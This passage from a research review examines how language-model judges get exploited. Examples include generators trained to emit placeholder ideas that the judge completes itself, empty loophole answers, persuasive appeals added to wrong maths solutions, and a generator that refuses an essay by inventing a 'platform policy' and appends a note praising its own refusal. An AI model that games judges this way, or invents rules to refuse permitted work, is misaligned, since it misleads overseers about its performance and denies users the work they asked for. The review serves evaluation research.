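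They also tried a cruder judge than a language model, scoring each opinion piece by how close it lay, in an embedding space, to a short description of the task. The highest-scoring texts became near copies of the description. The paper pairs four versions of the search that used this score with four that used a language model, and the human quality ratings favoured the language model every time: 1.7 against 1.3, 3.2 against 1.7, 4.3 against 2.1, and 3.7 against 2.3. Each figure comes from one set of five texts and two raters, who sometimes differed by more than a point on average, so the smallest gap means little, but the others are large enough to take seriously.

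Here, a search optimized against both kinds of judge, whereas nothing had optimized the tasks against the judge in the Crafter experiments. The language model remained more reliable under the search than one simple formula did.

The judge could also miss an improvement. As the generator grew from 13 to 70 billion parameters, average human ratings of its stories rose from 3.43 to 4.03, but the judge's totals showed no upward trend and were lowest for the largest generator. This is the opposite of exploitation, but it reflects the same weakness. The judge's scores did not track human ratings, so a search that used them to choose between generators would have picked the wrong one.

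### Human ratings after every revision

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, collected human ratings at each step of a run, which the story experiment lacked. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. A model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on four items (grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, and style), gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The same model, acting as author, then rewrote the essay with the judge's scores and comments in its prompt. The cycle ran five times. Each new version went forward whether or not it was better than the last, so there was no selection, and all the optimization pressure came from the judge's feedback.

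Pan and colleagues collected their independent scores with unusual care. They hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught humanities, and first tested them on essays of known quality. The annotators used the same rubric as the judge. Three of them scored each version of each essay, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores for the originals were similar to the human annotators' scores. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores remained well below them and fell at the last revision. This meets the definition of exploitation, and it happened within one prompt, without training or a thousand candidates to choose from.

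The judge's scores and the human scores both kept rising for grammar and punctuation, which readers can check against rules. On depth, detail and style, which depend on readers' taste, the annotators saw no further improvement after the first revision, and some of their scores fell in later revisions. Depth is the closest of the four items to novelty, because the rubric defines it as the development and uniqueness of ideas.

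Essay revision differs from open-ended search because there was no archive for a new draft to differ from. Pan and colleagues cite related work by Xu and others, also from 2024, which found that judges' scores became inflated over repeated refinement. Xu and others relied mostly on automatic comparison with reference texts and used one human annotator in one experiment.

### The same model with and without the history

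Pan and colleagues attribute their result to the author and judge roles misinterpreting the rubric in the same way, which leads the author to make changes that the judge wrongly rates as improvements.

One of their own controls suggests that explanation is incomplete. They had GPT-3.5 score the revised essays again without the record of earlier drafts and comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Since the weights were the same in both cases, the score inflation during the revisions must have depended on the history in the judge's prompt.

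They then varied how many previous rounds the author and the judge saw, testing all four combinations of one and three. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the two saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The second result is hard to explain. When the author saw only one round, a judge that saw three showed no significant inflation, even though it could see that the author had followed its advice at least as well as a judge that saw one. Seeing its advice followed is therefore probably not why the judge raises its score. Pan and colleagues suggest that identical prompts push the two roles toward the same misreading of the rubric. This fits the pattern, although it is not obvious why two extra rounds on one side should be enough to prevent the shared misreading. Each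 combination also included only 23 essays, so there may be inflation even where it was not significant.

With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller. The judge's scores exceeded the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores also rose, especially toward the end. Under the definition used here, the judge became a less reliable guide but was not exploited. Pan and colleagues take the smaller gap as a hint that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and newer ones have since replaced both. The experiment also never paired an author and a judge that used different models, so it can't separate the effect of a shared model from that of a shared history.

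### When the later score uses other criteria

Human raters cost money, so many studies use other language models to check the first judge. Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026) did this in *Recipes for Creativity*. They searched for recipes with an adapted version of FunSearch, an evolutionary method that earlier researchers had used to find mathematical programs. FunSearch shows a generator some high-scoring earlier candidates, asks for a new one, and keeps several populations separate so that they don't all converge on one idea. Each candidate was an entry for the 2024 Pillsbury Bake-Off, a baking contest, and had to use one of the sponsor's products, take less than 30 minutes to prepare and come with a short personal story.

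The judge inside the loop based 70 per cent of its score on the recipe (taste, appearance, creativity and crowd appeal) and 30 per cent on the story, including how well it expressed family traditions and personal passion. After the search, four language models scored the best recipe from each run for creativity on four dimensions adapted from a standard psychological test: richness of ideas, variety, originality and elaboration.

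A single round of generation earned an average of 4.00 out of 5 from the judge in the loop, and repeated search raised that to 4.71. The later creativity score stayed near 4.1. Longer searches did not improve creativity either, with runs of 5, 15 and 30 rounds averaging 3.92, 3.84 and 3.93. The same four models gave 30 recipes from the contest a lower average of 3.64, although the winning human recipe scored higher for originality than the generated ones.

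The two scores measured different things, so Anderson and colleagues call it unsurprising that the judge's score rose while the other stayed flat, although this pattern resembles exploitation. Creativity was one of four criteria for the recipe, so if the four counted equally, it made up less than a fifth of what the search was optimizing. The search may have found recipes that had more crowd appeal but were no more creative. Nobody cooked the recipes, so it's also possible that they only sounded tastier.

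Some of the gain may have come from the stories submitted with the recipes. One entry, for crescent rolls with yuzu, matcha and prosciutto, describes a childhood in a multicultural city and a love of Japanese and Italian food. The language model had no such childhood, but a story like this earns credit under the rubric, much as a judge of research ideas might give credit for a claim about where an idea came from. The later evaluation left out the stories because the contest had not published those behind the human entries, so the second score would not include any gain from better stories. The paper does not break down the gain, so it is unknown how much came from the stories.

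One of the four evaluators, a 17-billion-parameter model from Meta, also served as the judge during the search. If that overlap had any effect, it should have carried some of the gain over into the creativity score, so the lack of change in that score is a little more convincing.

In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues replaced this judge with a smaller model of 8 billion parameters. Searches guided by the smaller model ended with creativity scores about 0.16 points higher, though originality did not change. The researchers conclude that the choice of judge matters more than the length of the search. The direction of the effect is interesting because one would expect the larger model to judge better, but the effect is small. The choice of judge and the generator's sampling temperature together explained about 2 per cent of the variation in creativity scores.

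### When the search's own judge keeps the score

The best case for searching against a judge comes from Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*. They expected that a vague question such as "Is this chart good?" would make a judge's answers erratic, and that a search might evolve solutions that merely fit the judge's biases. Their system, MADE, therefore has one model break each task into small requirements that a judge can check separately, such as whether the chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. GPT-4o answers yes or no for each requirement and comments on what is missing. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, then revises the best two of four solutions. The process lasts three rounds.

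Over three rounds on DevAI, a set of software tasks, MADE's search raised the share of requirements met from 48.5 per cent in its first generation to 61.9 per cent, a gain of 13.4 points. The paper puts most stress on a larger rise, from 39.9 to 61.9 per cent, but the 39.9 is the score of GPT-Pilot, the strongest rival. Over the same rounds, the share of tasks with every requirement met fell from 3.64 to 1.82 per cent, which seems to be a drop from two tasks to one and is too small to mean much.

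GPT-Pilot's score also depends heavily on who scores it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), the paper that introduced DevAI, reports five assessments of the same GPT-Pilot output. In some, the assessor was an agent, a model with tools for finding and reading the relevant files. Some assessors also had a log of how GPT-Pilot had worked.

| Who assessed GPT-Pilot's output | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Language model, without the log | 4.1% |
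| Agent, without the log | 39.9% |
| Language model, with the log | 33.1% |
| Agent, with the log | 30.6% |
| Three human experts, after discussion | 29.0% |

The human figure took 86.5 hours to produce. It isn't perfect either, because the experts disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of requirements before they settled on a common answer. But it is 11 points below the figure that Zhao and colleagues use. Their numbers for all three rival systems match the agent's assessments without the log to two decimal places, so they almost certainly took them from there. They don't state what scored MADE's own output on DevAI. If it was MADE's judge, they are comparing results from two different scorers, and a change of scorer alone can move GPT-Pilot's result from 4 per cent to 40.

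According to the paper, the final scores on two of the other three benchmarks came from the "judge" agent, the same role whose approval the search had been maximizing. On these, MADE raised the average score from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 on BigGen, a test of reasoning and planning, and from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100 on MatPlotBench, a test of drawing charts. The paper doesn't identify the scorer for InfoBench, where the share of difficult instructions followed in every detail rose from 72 to 95 per cent. The poetry experiment by Bradley and colleagues also had no separate judge, since GPT-4 both wrote and rated the poems, and their human study covered only the stories and opinions.

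None of this shows that MADE exploited its judge, and much of the gain is probably real. In the chart task, the judge looks at the finished image, not at the code or a description of it, so persuasive wording can't easily hide a flaw such as a missing title. The final score also compares the image with a reference picture. In one example, the first attempt drew the solution to an equation as scattered dots. The evolved version drew a smooth heat map that closely resembles the reference, and a human reader can see that it is better.

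When the judge gave only a numerical score, without comments, MADE reached 54.3 on the chart task instead of 59.9. A single attempt by GPT-4.1-mini scored 46.2, so MADE kept about three fifths of its gain without the comments. The other two fifths could come from useful corrections or from advice about what this judge scores highly. Because the same judge also did the final scoring, the results can't be used to separate the two.

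Zhao and colleagues also checked that the judge was consistent. Its scores for the same chart hardly changed when they added noise to the image or made the model's sampling more random, and they changed least for the highest-scoring charts. This rules out the possibility that the search was only selecting charts with lucky scores, but a consistent judge can still overrate the same feature every time. A search can exploit that kind of error more easily than a random one, because a chart's descendants can inherit the overrated feature but not a lucky score.

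The method also works only if the requirements can be written down. Most people would agree on the answer to "Does the title exist?" A novelty judge could be given questions about whether an idea uses a different mechanism or makes a different prediction, but someone would still have to decide which differences matter, and open-ended search uses a language model to make that decision.

### A filter for novelty

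Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had a judge assess novelty itself. Teams of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented ways to train unwanted behaviours out of small language models, including power seeking and sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. The agents tried to raise each method's benchmark scores. Left alone, they tended to settle on a single approach. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

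For these two behaviours, Chen and colleagues ran the search again with a filter. An agent could train a model with its proposed method only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated the method above 60 out of 100 for "surprise", meaning how unlikely it was that a researcher who knew the literature would think of it. The judge could search the web and was instructed to look for earlier work before giving a high score. An agent whose proposal failed lost that iteration but could submit new proposals without limit.

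The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Ideas that experienced human researchers proposed for the same problems scored 36 and 41, though those had not been filtered. On the benchmarks, the filtered search beat the unfiltered one for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking.

The surprise scale that filtered the proposals was also one of the two scales used to measure the winners' novelty. The other was dissimilarity from published work. Proposals needed a surprise score above 60 to pass the filter, so the method's later scores of 64 and 66 on much the same test mostly show that the filter worked. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each rated every idea twice on each scale. Sonnet 5 had been the filter, and Opus 4.8 had written the proposals. Only Fable 5 had played no part in the search, and it comes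 from the same company as the other two.

The scores aren't entirely circular, though. A method that passed because of one lucky rating should have scored lower when the panel rated it afresh, but neither winner fell below 60. Sonnet 5 also can't easily account for the rise by itself. Even if it had given the new sycophancy method 100, the other two models would have averaged 46, above the earlier panel average of 39. A preference shared by all three models is the more serious possibility. Kim and colleagues found that models from one company tend to make the same mistakes. If Claude models in general mistake an elaborate combination of known techniques for a surprising one, fresh ratings from the same family would not expose the error. Web search helps with a different weakness by letting the judge find an old idea that its training had missed.

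Because agents could resubmit proposals without limit, it is also unclear how strong the selection pressure was. A proposal accepted on the thirtieth attempt has gone through much more selection than one accepted on the first, and the paper doesn't report how many proposals the filter rejected. The agents were capable of resubmitting work in the hope of a lucky score, since Chen and colleagues caught some of them doing this with an unchanged method on the benchmarks.

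The quality of the methods was checked better than their novelty, using Petri, an automated audit that the search did not optimize against. Petri puts a trained model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. On power seeking, the model trained with the filtered method behaved far more safely in the audit than the one trained with the unfiltered method. On sycophancy, the filtered method did worse than the unfiltered one and only slightly better than no training, although it had scored higher on the benchmarks. There was only one filtered search for each behaviour, so either result could be due to chance.

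## Experiments that train a generator on a judge's verdicts

In a further group of experiments, researchers trained the generator itself on a judge's verdicts.

### How a verdict changes the weights

The experiments below all use versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of answers, usually eight, and the judge scores every one. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

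advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

The algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap limits the size of each update. The generator then writes new answers with the updated weights, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps.

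Suppose the judge only accepts or rejects answers. If it accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts five, each of them has an advantage of about 0.7. An accepted answer therefore changes the weights most when the judge rejects the rest of its group. The calculation uses only the scores, so an answer that tricks the judge is reinforced as strongly as a good idea would be.

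Each time the judge accepts a trick, training makes the generator more likely to use it again, so a trick too rare to matter at the start can end up in most of the generator's output. A search that only selects among samples leaves the generator unchanged, so a trick that appears once in 10,000 candidates will be just as rare in the next 10,000.

### Ideas that the judge completed itself

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a generator, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, to read a research question and propose a method. The judge reads the question, the proposal and the abstract of a real paper that answered the question. It gives a reward of 1 if the proposed method matches the paper's and 0 if it doesn't. The papers came from the machine-learning conferences ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025, and the researchers removed any that predated the generator's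 knowledge cutoff. They had the judge look for a match because language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. The reward therefore favours ideas that reviewers have already accepted.

In one run, the average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs, or passes through the training questions, then rose sharply and levelled off near 1 by epoch 11. When Salimi and colleagues read the rewarded answers, they found empty templates such as "... your answer here ...", although from the reward curve alone it looked as if the model was learning to do research. The judge, which had the question and the real abstract in its prompt, had supplied the missing idea in its own reasoning. It then matched its own idea to the abstract and rewarded the generator.

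The submissions contained no ideas, so it is clear even without human ratings that quality had not risen. Salimi and colleagues call the generator's behaviour intentional, but reinforcement of an accident would look the same. The generator's instructions, printed in the paper, have bracketed placeholders where the idea should go, and a small model will sometimes copy a placeholder instead of filling it in. If the judge rewarded one such copy, training would have made the next more likely. This explanation is a guess, because the paper does not trace how the first placeholder got into a submission.

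The outputs of other runs drifted less dramatically. Some ideas became far too long, some were very specific but irrelevant to the question, and others were vague and generic. A vague idea may succeed with the judge much as a placeholder does, by leaving it to fill in the details that would make the idea match.

### What 177 cases can show about a repaired judge

To repair the judge, Salimi and colleagues collected 177 examples from several training runs, including some that had exploited earlier judges. Seven experts labelled each one as a match or not. The researchers then tried more than 50 prompts and several designs. They measured *precision*, the share of ideas accepted by the judge that the experts also accepted, and *recall*, the share of the experts' matches that the judge accepted.

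| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the texts in an embedding space | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Overlap of key terms | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Checklist of required elements | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| One call to a language model | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Novelty comparison in the style of peer review | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Final judge with three roles | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The final judge has two "analysts" that compare the methods and challenge each other, and an "evaluator" that reads their debate and decides. All three run on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A simpler version with one analyst reached a precision of 0.906. To counter the known exploit, the instructions tell the analysts not to invent an idea when the submission is only a placeholder. The novelty comparison is the closest of these designs to a judge in open-ended search. According to the paper, it prevented some exploits but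 introduced new ones that manipulated the novelty verdict.

Salimi and colleagues sensibly accept the low recall because a false reward can teach the generator a bad habit, while a missed good idea only slows it down. But the precision of 1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks. The recall and accuracy in the paper imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were real matches and that the final judge accepted about 17. A judge that was wrong in one of every ten acceptances would still get all 17 right about one time in six. The researchers repeated the test five times, but this adds little because they used the same cases. They had also tried dozens of judges on these cases and kept the best, so some of its lead is probably due to chance.

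A more basic problem, which even a much larger test set wouldn't fix, is that the 177 ideas came from generators trained against earlier judges, so they contain the tricks that worked on those judges. A generator trained against the new judge will produce different ideas, and the judge's precision depends on which ideas it is given. Suppose the new judge always accepts some trick that appears once in 10,000 ideas. A set of 177 would almost certainly contain no example of it. But training with eight ideas for each of 2,476 questions, over 15 epochs, produces about 300,000 ideas, which would include about 30 rewarded uses of the trick even before reinforcement made it more common. To test robustness directly, researchers could train a new generator against the new judge until the reward stopped rising, then have experts who hadn't seen the scores evaluate the ideas accepted at the end.

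The researchers collected human ratings of their final generator's ideas for 30 open questions from doctoral students. The ideas averaged 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, against 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model, but scored slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). The trained generator was clearly not producing placeholders again. However, it wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it judged most novel, while the untrained model submitted its only idea, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of selection.

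### How deeply different judges fail

Experiments on problems with known answers can measure how far a generator's real performance departs from the judge's verdicts during training, which *Debate as Reward* could not do. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used this measurement to test whether exploitation depends on the gap in ability between generator and judge, or on how good the judge is regardless of the generator.

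The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. The judge read a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and predicted whether the solution was right. There were 12 pairings of generator and judge. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The "fooled fraction" below measures how much worse the judge became at rejecting wrong answers. It is 0 if the judge accepts no larger a share of them than at the start, and 1 if it accepts them all. These are the results for the smaller generator, whose accuracy was 33 per cent before training:

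| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, before → after | Accuracy after 150 steps | Fooled fraction late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
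| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

Acceptance rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. As a control, Wang trained both generators with the true answers as the reward. The larger one gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it failed to improve when trained on their verdicts. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so flat accuracy with that generator is not enough to fault a judge. The drops in accuracy under the weaker judges are stronger evidence against them.

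The wrong answers that the judge accepted looked like ordinary solutions. In one, the generator worked out correctly that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang and an AI agent read 220 of the accepted wrong answers and found that the generator had set up the problem wrongly in 127 and made an arithmetic slip in 54. Accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than rejected ones, so padding does not explain why the judge accepted them.

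The fooled fraction tracked the judge's AUC, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings and a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Its correlation with the gap in ability was weaker (−0.30) and could have been zero. In a comparison that Wang specified in advance, the small generator faced the 3B Qwen judge and the larger generator faced the 7B one. The first pairing had the larger gap in the judge's favour, so on the gap account its judge should have held out at least as long. It failed 3.5 times sooner. Still, the data can't formally separate the two explanations, because AUC is also part of the formula for the gap. Only one judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved the problems about equally well, so the experiment says little about generators that are clearly more capable than their judges. (Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and drafted the paper, and Wang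 checked the results.)

The runs also give a rough idea of how strongly training optimizes a generator against the judge. In the two runs where KL was measured, the larger generator had moved between 13.5 and 15.8 units of KL from its starting point when the 7B judge's fooled fraction passed 0.3. By the best-of-n formula, a search would need between 2 million and 20 million candidates to move that far. KL is only a rough guide to optimization pressure, because training also changes the generator in ways that don't affect the judge's verdicts.

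### Which flaw a generator exploits first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether training first finds the judge's flaw with the highest *exposure*, which may not be its worst flaw. Exposure is the rate at which the generator produces a flaw multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it, since training can reinforce a flaw only if both happen. For example, with 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in 2 per cent of answers and is accepted 60 per cent of the time leads to about three rewarded answers per step.

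The generator was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges compared its answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones. The flaws were 14 kinds of empty answer that earlier work had shown to fool such judges, including a lone opening bracket, the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim to be correct. The untrained generator produced these in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on data containing each flaw at a chosen rate. They then recorded their predictions before training it against a judge.

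Of 36 main runs with seven judges, 12 ended in exploitation. In all 12, the first flaw to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the flaw the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the flaw the generator produced most often in only 2. Six further runs used two flaws each, chosen so that a prediction based on exposure would differ from one based on either the judge's acceptance rate or how often the generator produced each flaw. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six. Three control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

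These results complicate the finding that better judges fail less severely. One judge had an overall accuracy of 0.979, against 0.933 for the older model it was fine-tuned from, but it accepted the lone bracket on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the older model. On hard problems, the generator exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in a single run. A judge can be highly accurate on ordinary answers and still have a serious flaw on unusual ones. Wang found fluent wrong solutions of a kind that ordinary test answers include, so AUC was more likely to predict the damage there.

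Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so an accepted trick was one of few accepted answers in its group and received a large advantage. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, and the same trick received a much smaller advantage. This suggests a drawback to the strict judge in *Debate as Reward*. If it rejects 70 per cent of good ideas, any trick it accepts will often be the only accepted answer in its group. Salimi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without the division by standard deviation, which would reduce the effect but not remove it.

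Lyu and colleagues also patched the judge in four runs by adding a rule that rejected one flaw outright. They correctly predicted which flaw would come next in three of them. Where they blocked the flaw that had originally dominated, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different flaw. In several runs without a patch, a flaw that the judge accepted more often replaced the initially dominant one. Exposure measured at the start can't predict these later changes, because the rate at which the generator produces each flaw has changed by then.

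### When a second judge approves as well

Most requests to a language model have no correct answer to check against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions that included creative writing. Their independent measure was a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, which they called the gold judge. They trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models, on the gold judge's scores, then used these smaller judges to train the generators.

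Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others were reasoning judges, trained on the gold judge's analyses to write their own before scoring. Every generator trained with a judge that scored immediately learned to exploit it. The generator's scores from the small judge rose toward the maximum of 9, while its scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

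A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did little to predict whether generators would exploit it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14B judge given the gold judge's written criteria for each request scored 89.7, and an 8B reasoning judge scored 89.3. Generators trained on the 14B judge learned to exploit it and their scores from the gold judge fell, while generators trained on the 8B judge got increasingly high scores from both that judge and the gold judge.

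The researchers found by reading the outputs that this was not a success. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, one generator, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, refused, citing a "platform policy". It then wrote a marker as if to end its response, added a note stating that the response had correctly refused the task, and made up a policy against such essays. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this strategy. The gold judge's scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which they attribute to the generators discovering an effective strategy.

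The note is clearly an inflated self-description. It evaluates the answer for the judge, and the judge gave it credit. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times but could not block the trick. It also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares two answers to the same request. The Llama generator scored 89.6 per cent for creative writing, compared with 85.2 for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4 for OpenAI's o3. Generators built on two other models did not do as well there.

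Another generator, trained on a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned to supplement the user's request with requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and marked the rival answer down for missing them. A generator could do something similar in a research proposal by stating what a good solution must achieve and then proposing one that fits.

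The reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its standards. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's analyses, generators exploited those judges but no longer scored well with the gold judge. OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, so errors that the two models share may partly explain the benchmark result. The repaired judge in *Debate as Reward* also uses GPT-OSS-120B for all three of its roles. The model's task there was narrower, but the refusals show that careful instructions don't always protect it from text written to influence it.

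### From correct answers to interesting ones

GRPO works the same way whatever the judge is assessing, so training on verdicts about interest can reinforce a rare trick, just as training on verdicts about mathematics can. A fixed test set also deserves distrust in both cases, because training changes what the generator submits. Numbers such as how many steps exploitation takes probably don't carry over from mathematics to interest.

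Exposure is likely to matter more for claims that an idea is interesting, because a generator doesn't need special training to produce them. A generator rarely answers with a lone bracket, but sentences about filling a critical gap or departing from existing paradigms are common in scientific writing and in the output of models that have learned from it. If a judge gives even modest credit for such sentences, their exposure is high from the first step. Nobody can calculate that exposure exactly, because there is no answer key for whether an idea is interesting. Lyu and colleagues could count how often a judge accepted an empty answer because they knew the answer was wrong.

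In these experiments, the generator answered each prompt separately, so it could repeat the same trick without penalty. Training against a judge that checks an archive would instead favour tricks that can take a new form each time, such as moving a familiar method to a new field. These tricks are harder to spot by reading a few outputs.

Human ratings would be the obvious substitute for an answer key, and in *Debate as Reward* they conflict with a model's ratings. A separate evaluator, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, scored several systems' ideas on questions taken from the conference papers. On both conferences' questions, it rated ideas from three rival systems (GPT Researcher, ResearchAgent and LDC) as more novel than those from the untrained Qwen generator. The human experts, who worked with the doctoral students' questions, rated all three systems' ideas as less novel. The difference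 in questions may explain part of this disagreement. Training on a judge's verdicts can't explain all of it, because two of the three systems work by prompting and had no such training.

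## Tests that change the wording or surface and keep the substance

Rewriting a candidate without changing its substance and checking whether its score changes can reveal a judge's weaknesses before a search finds them. These tests apply no search pressure and measure only the judge's rate, one of the two that make up a flaw's exposure. They therefore show how much a trick would raise a score, but not how often a generator would come across it.

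### Persuasive sentences added to wrong answers

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested judges on mathematics, where persuasive language cannot make a wrong solution right. They took up to 100 problems from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. Human annotators checked that each solution had a clear line of reasoning. Fourteen language models then scored the solutions for correctness from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive language. The added language used seven kinds of appeal, with five templates for each.

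The table covers four of the judges (two sizes of Qwen 2.5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) on all six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases for each appeal.

| Appeal | What the added text claims | Cases where the score rose | Average change over all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer made an effort and trusts the judge to reflect it | 23 | +2.2% |
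| Identity | A model that values logic will naturally agree | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to see the solution's merit | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | The solution may have flaws, but the writer worked hard in difficult circumstances | 7 | −1.0% |

The last column averages the changes that Hwang and colleagues report for each case. Their own averages are higher (3.55 per cent for consistency, for example) because they count only the cases where the score rose. This matters most for the last two rows, where they report gains of 1.4 per cent for majority and 0.9 for pity, but both appeals lowered the score on average across all 24 cases. Pity may have failed because it admits that the solution may have flaws, which a judge can fairly treat as a warning.

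These effects are small. The largest was an 8 per cent increase, when the consistency appeal raised GPT-3.5's average score on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. On average, that appeal added about a tenth of a point. The judges' leniency without any appeal was a much bigger error. Wrong solutions already averaged between 2.6 and 4.4 points out of 5, although a solution with one mistake may deserve partial credit.

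GPT-4o was the hardest of the judges to persuade. Across its 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, the scores it gave fell by 0.7 per cent on average, and the claim of majority support lowered them on every benchmark. But a search would favour whichever of the seven appeals worked, and the consistency appeal raised GPT-4o's scores by an average of 1.7 per cent.

The paper concludes that larger models are no safer. The Llama judge with 70 billion parameters raised its scores in more cases than the one with 8 billion, and GPT-4o did so in more cases than GPT-4o mini. But in these counts, a rise of 0.1 per cent weighs as much as a rise of 5 per cent. The average change in scores was smaller for the larger of the two Qwen judges in the table (1.1 per cent against 1.5), so the evidence on size is mixed.

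With the smaller Qwen judge, combining the consistency and identity appeals raised scores by 7.8 per cent on average, about twice the sum of their separate effects. A search that builds each candidate on an earlier one could accumulate such appeals over many rounds.

A small effect also matters more when candidates are close, which should be common in a mature archive. In another test, the same judge compared two solutions to each of 100 problems. The first solution won 36 per cent of the time, the second won 41 per cent, and the rest were ties. Adding the consistency appeal to the first solution raised its share to 42 per cent. The second solution's share hardly changed, so nearly all the gain came from ties.

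Hwang and colleagues tried two changes to the judge's prompt. A warning to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution reduced the effect of some appeals, including those to consistency, but did little against appeals to identity and reciprocity. An instruction to reason step by step before scoring tended to make the problem worse because the judge worked the persuasive claims into its own justification. They ran this test with one judge on one benchmark, where every appeal had already raised scores by less than 2 per cent. That left little room to measure an improvement, so the result is weak evidence about warnings in general.

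The ranking of the appeals probably doesn't carry over to judgments of novelty. Telling a judge that it has approved similar reasoning before suggests that a mathematical solution is sound, but that a research idea is a repeat. The appeals to authority and identity have more obvious counterparts in a research proposal, which might mention experts' interest or claim to offer exactly what an open-minded reviewer looks for.

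### Rewriting a whole paper

A designer could remove a sentence that praises the judge more easily than favourable wording spread through a whole document. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) took 60 randomly chosen papers from ICLR 2026 and had a language model rewrite each one once, for about 25 cents. They used four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.5), giving 24 conditions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. All three reviewers raised scores more often than they lowered them, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise theirs more than Claude did.

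Baumann and colleagues attribute the rise to changes in style. In one of two checks, they counted the words that the rewriting model added and removed across all 60 papers. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" increased most, with 78 per cent more added than removed, followed by emphatic words such as "strong" and "robust", with 45 per cent more. Linking words and stock academic words decreased slightly.

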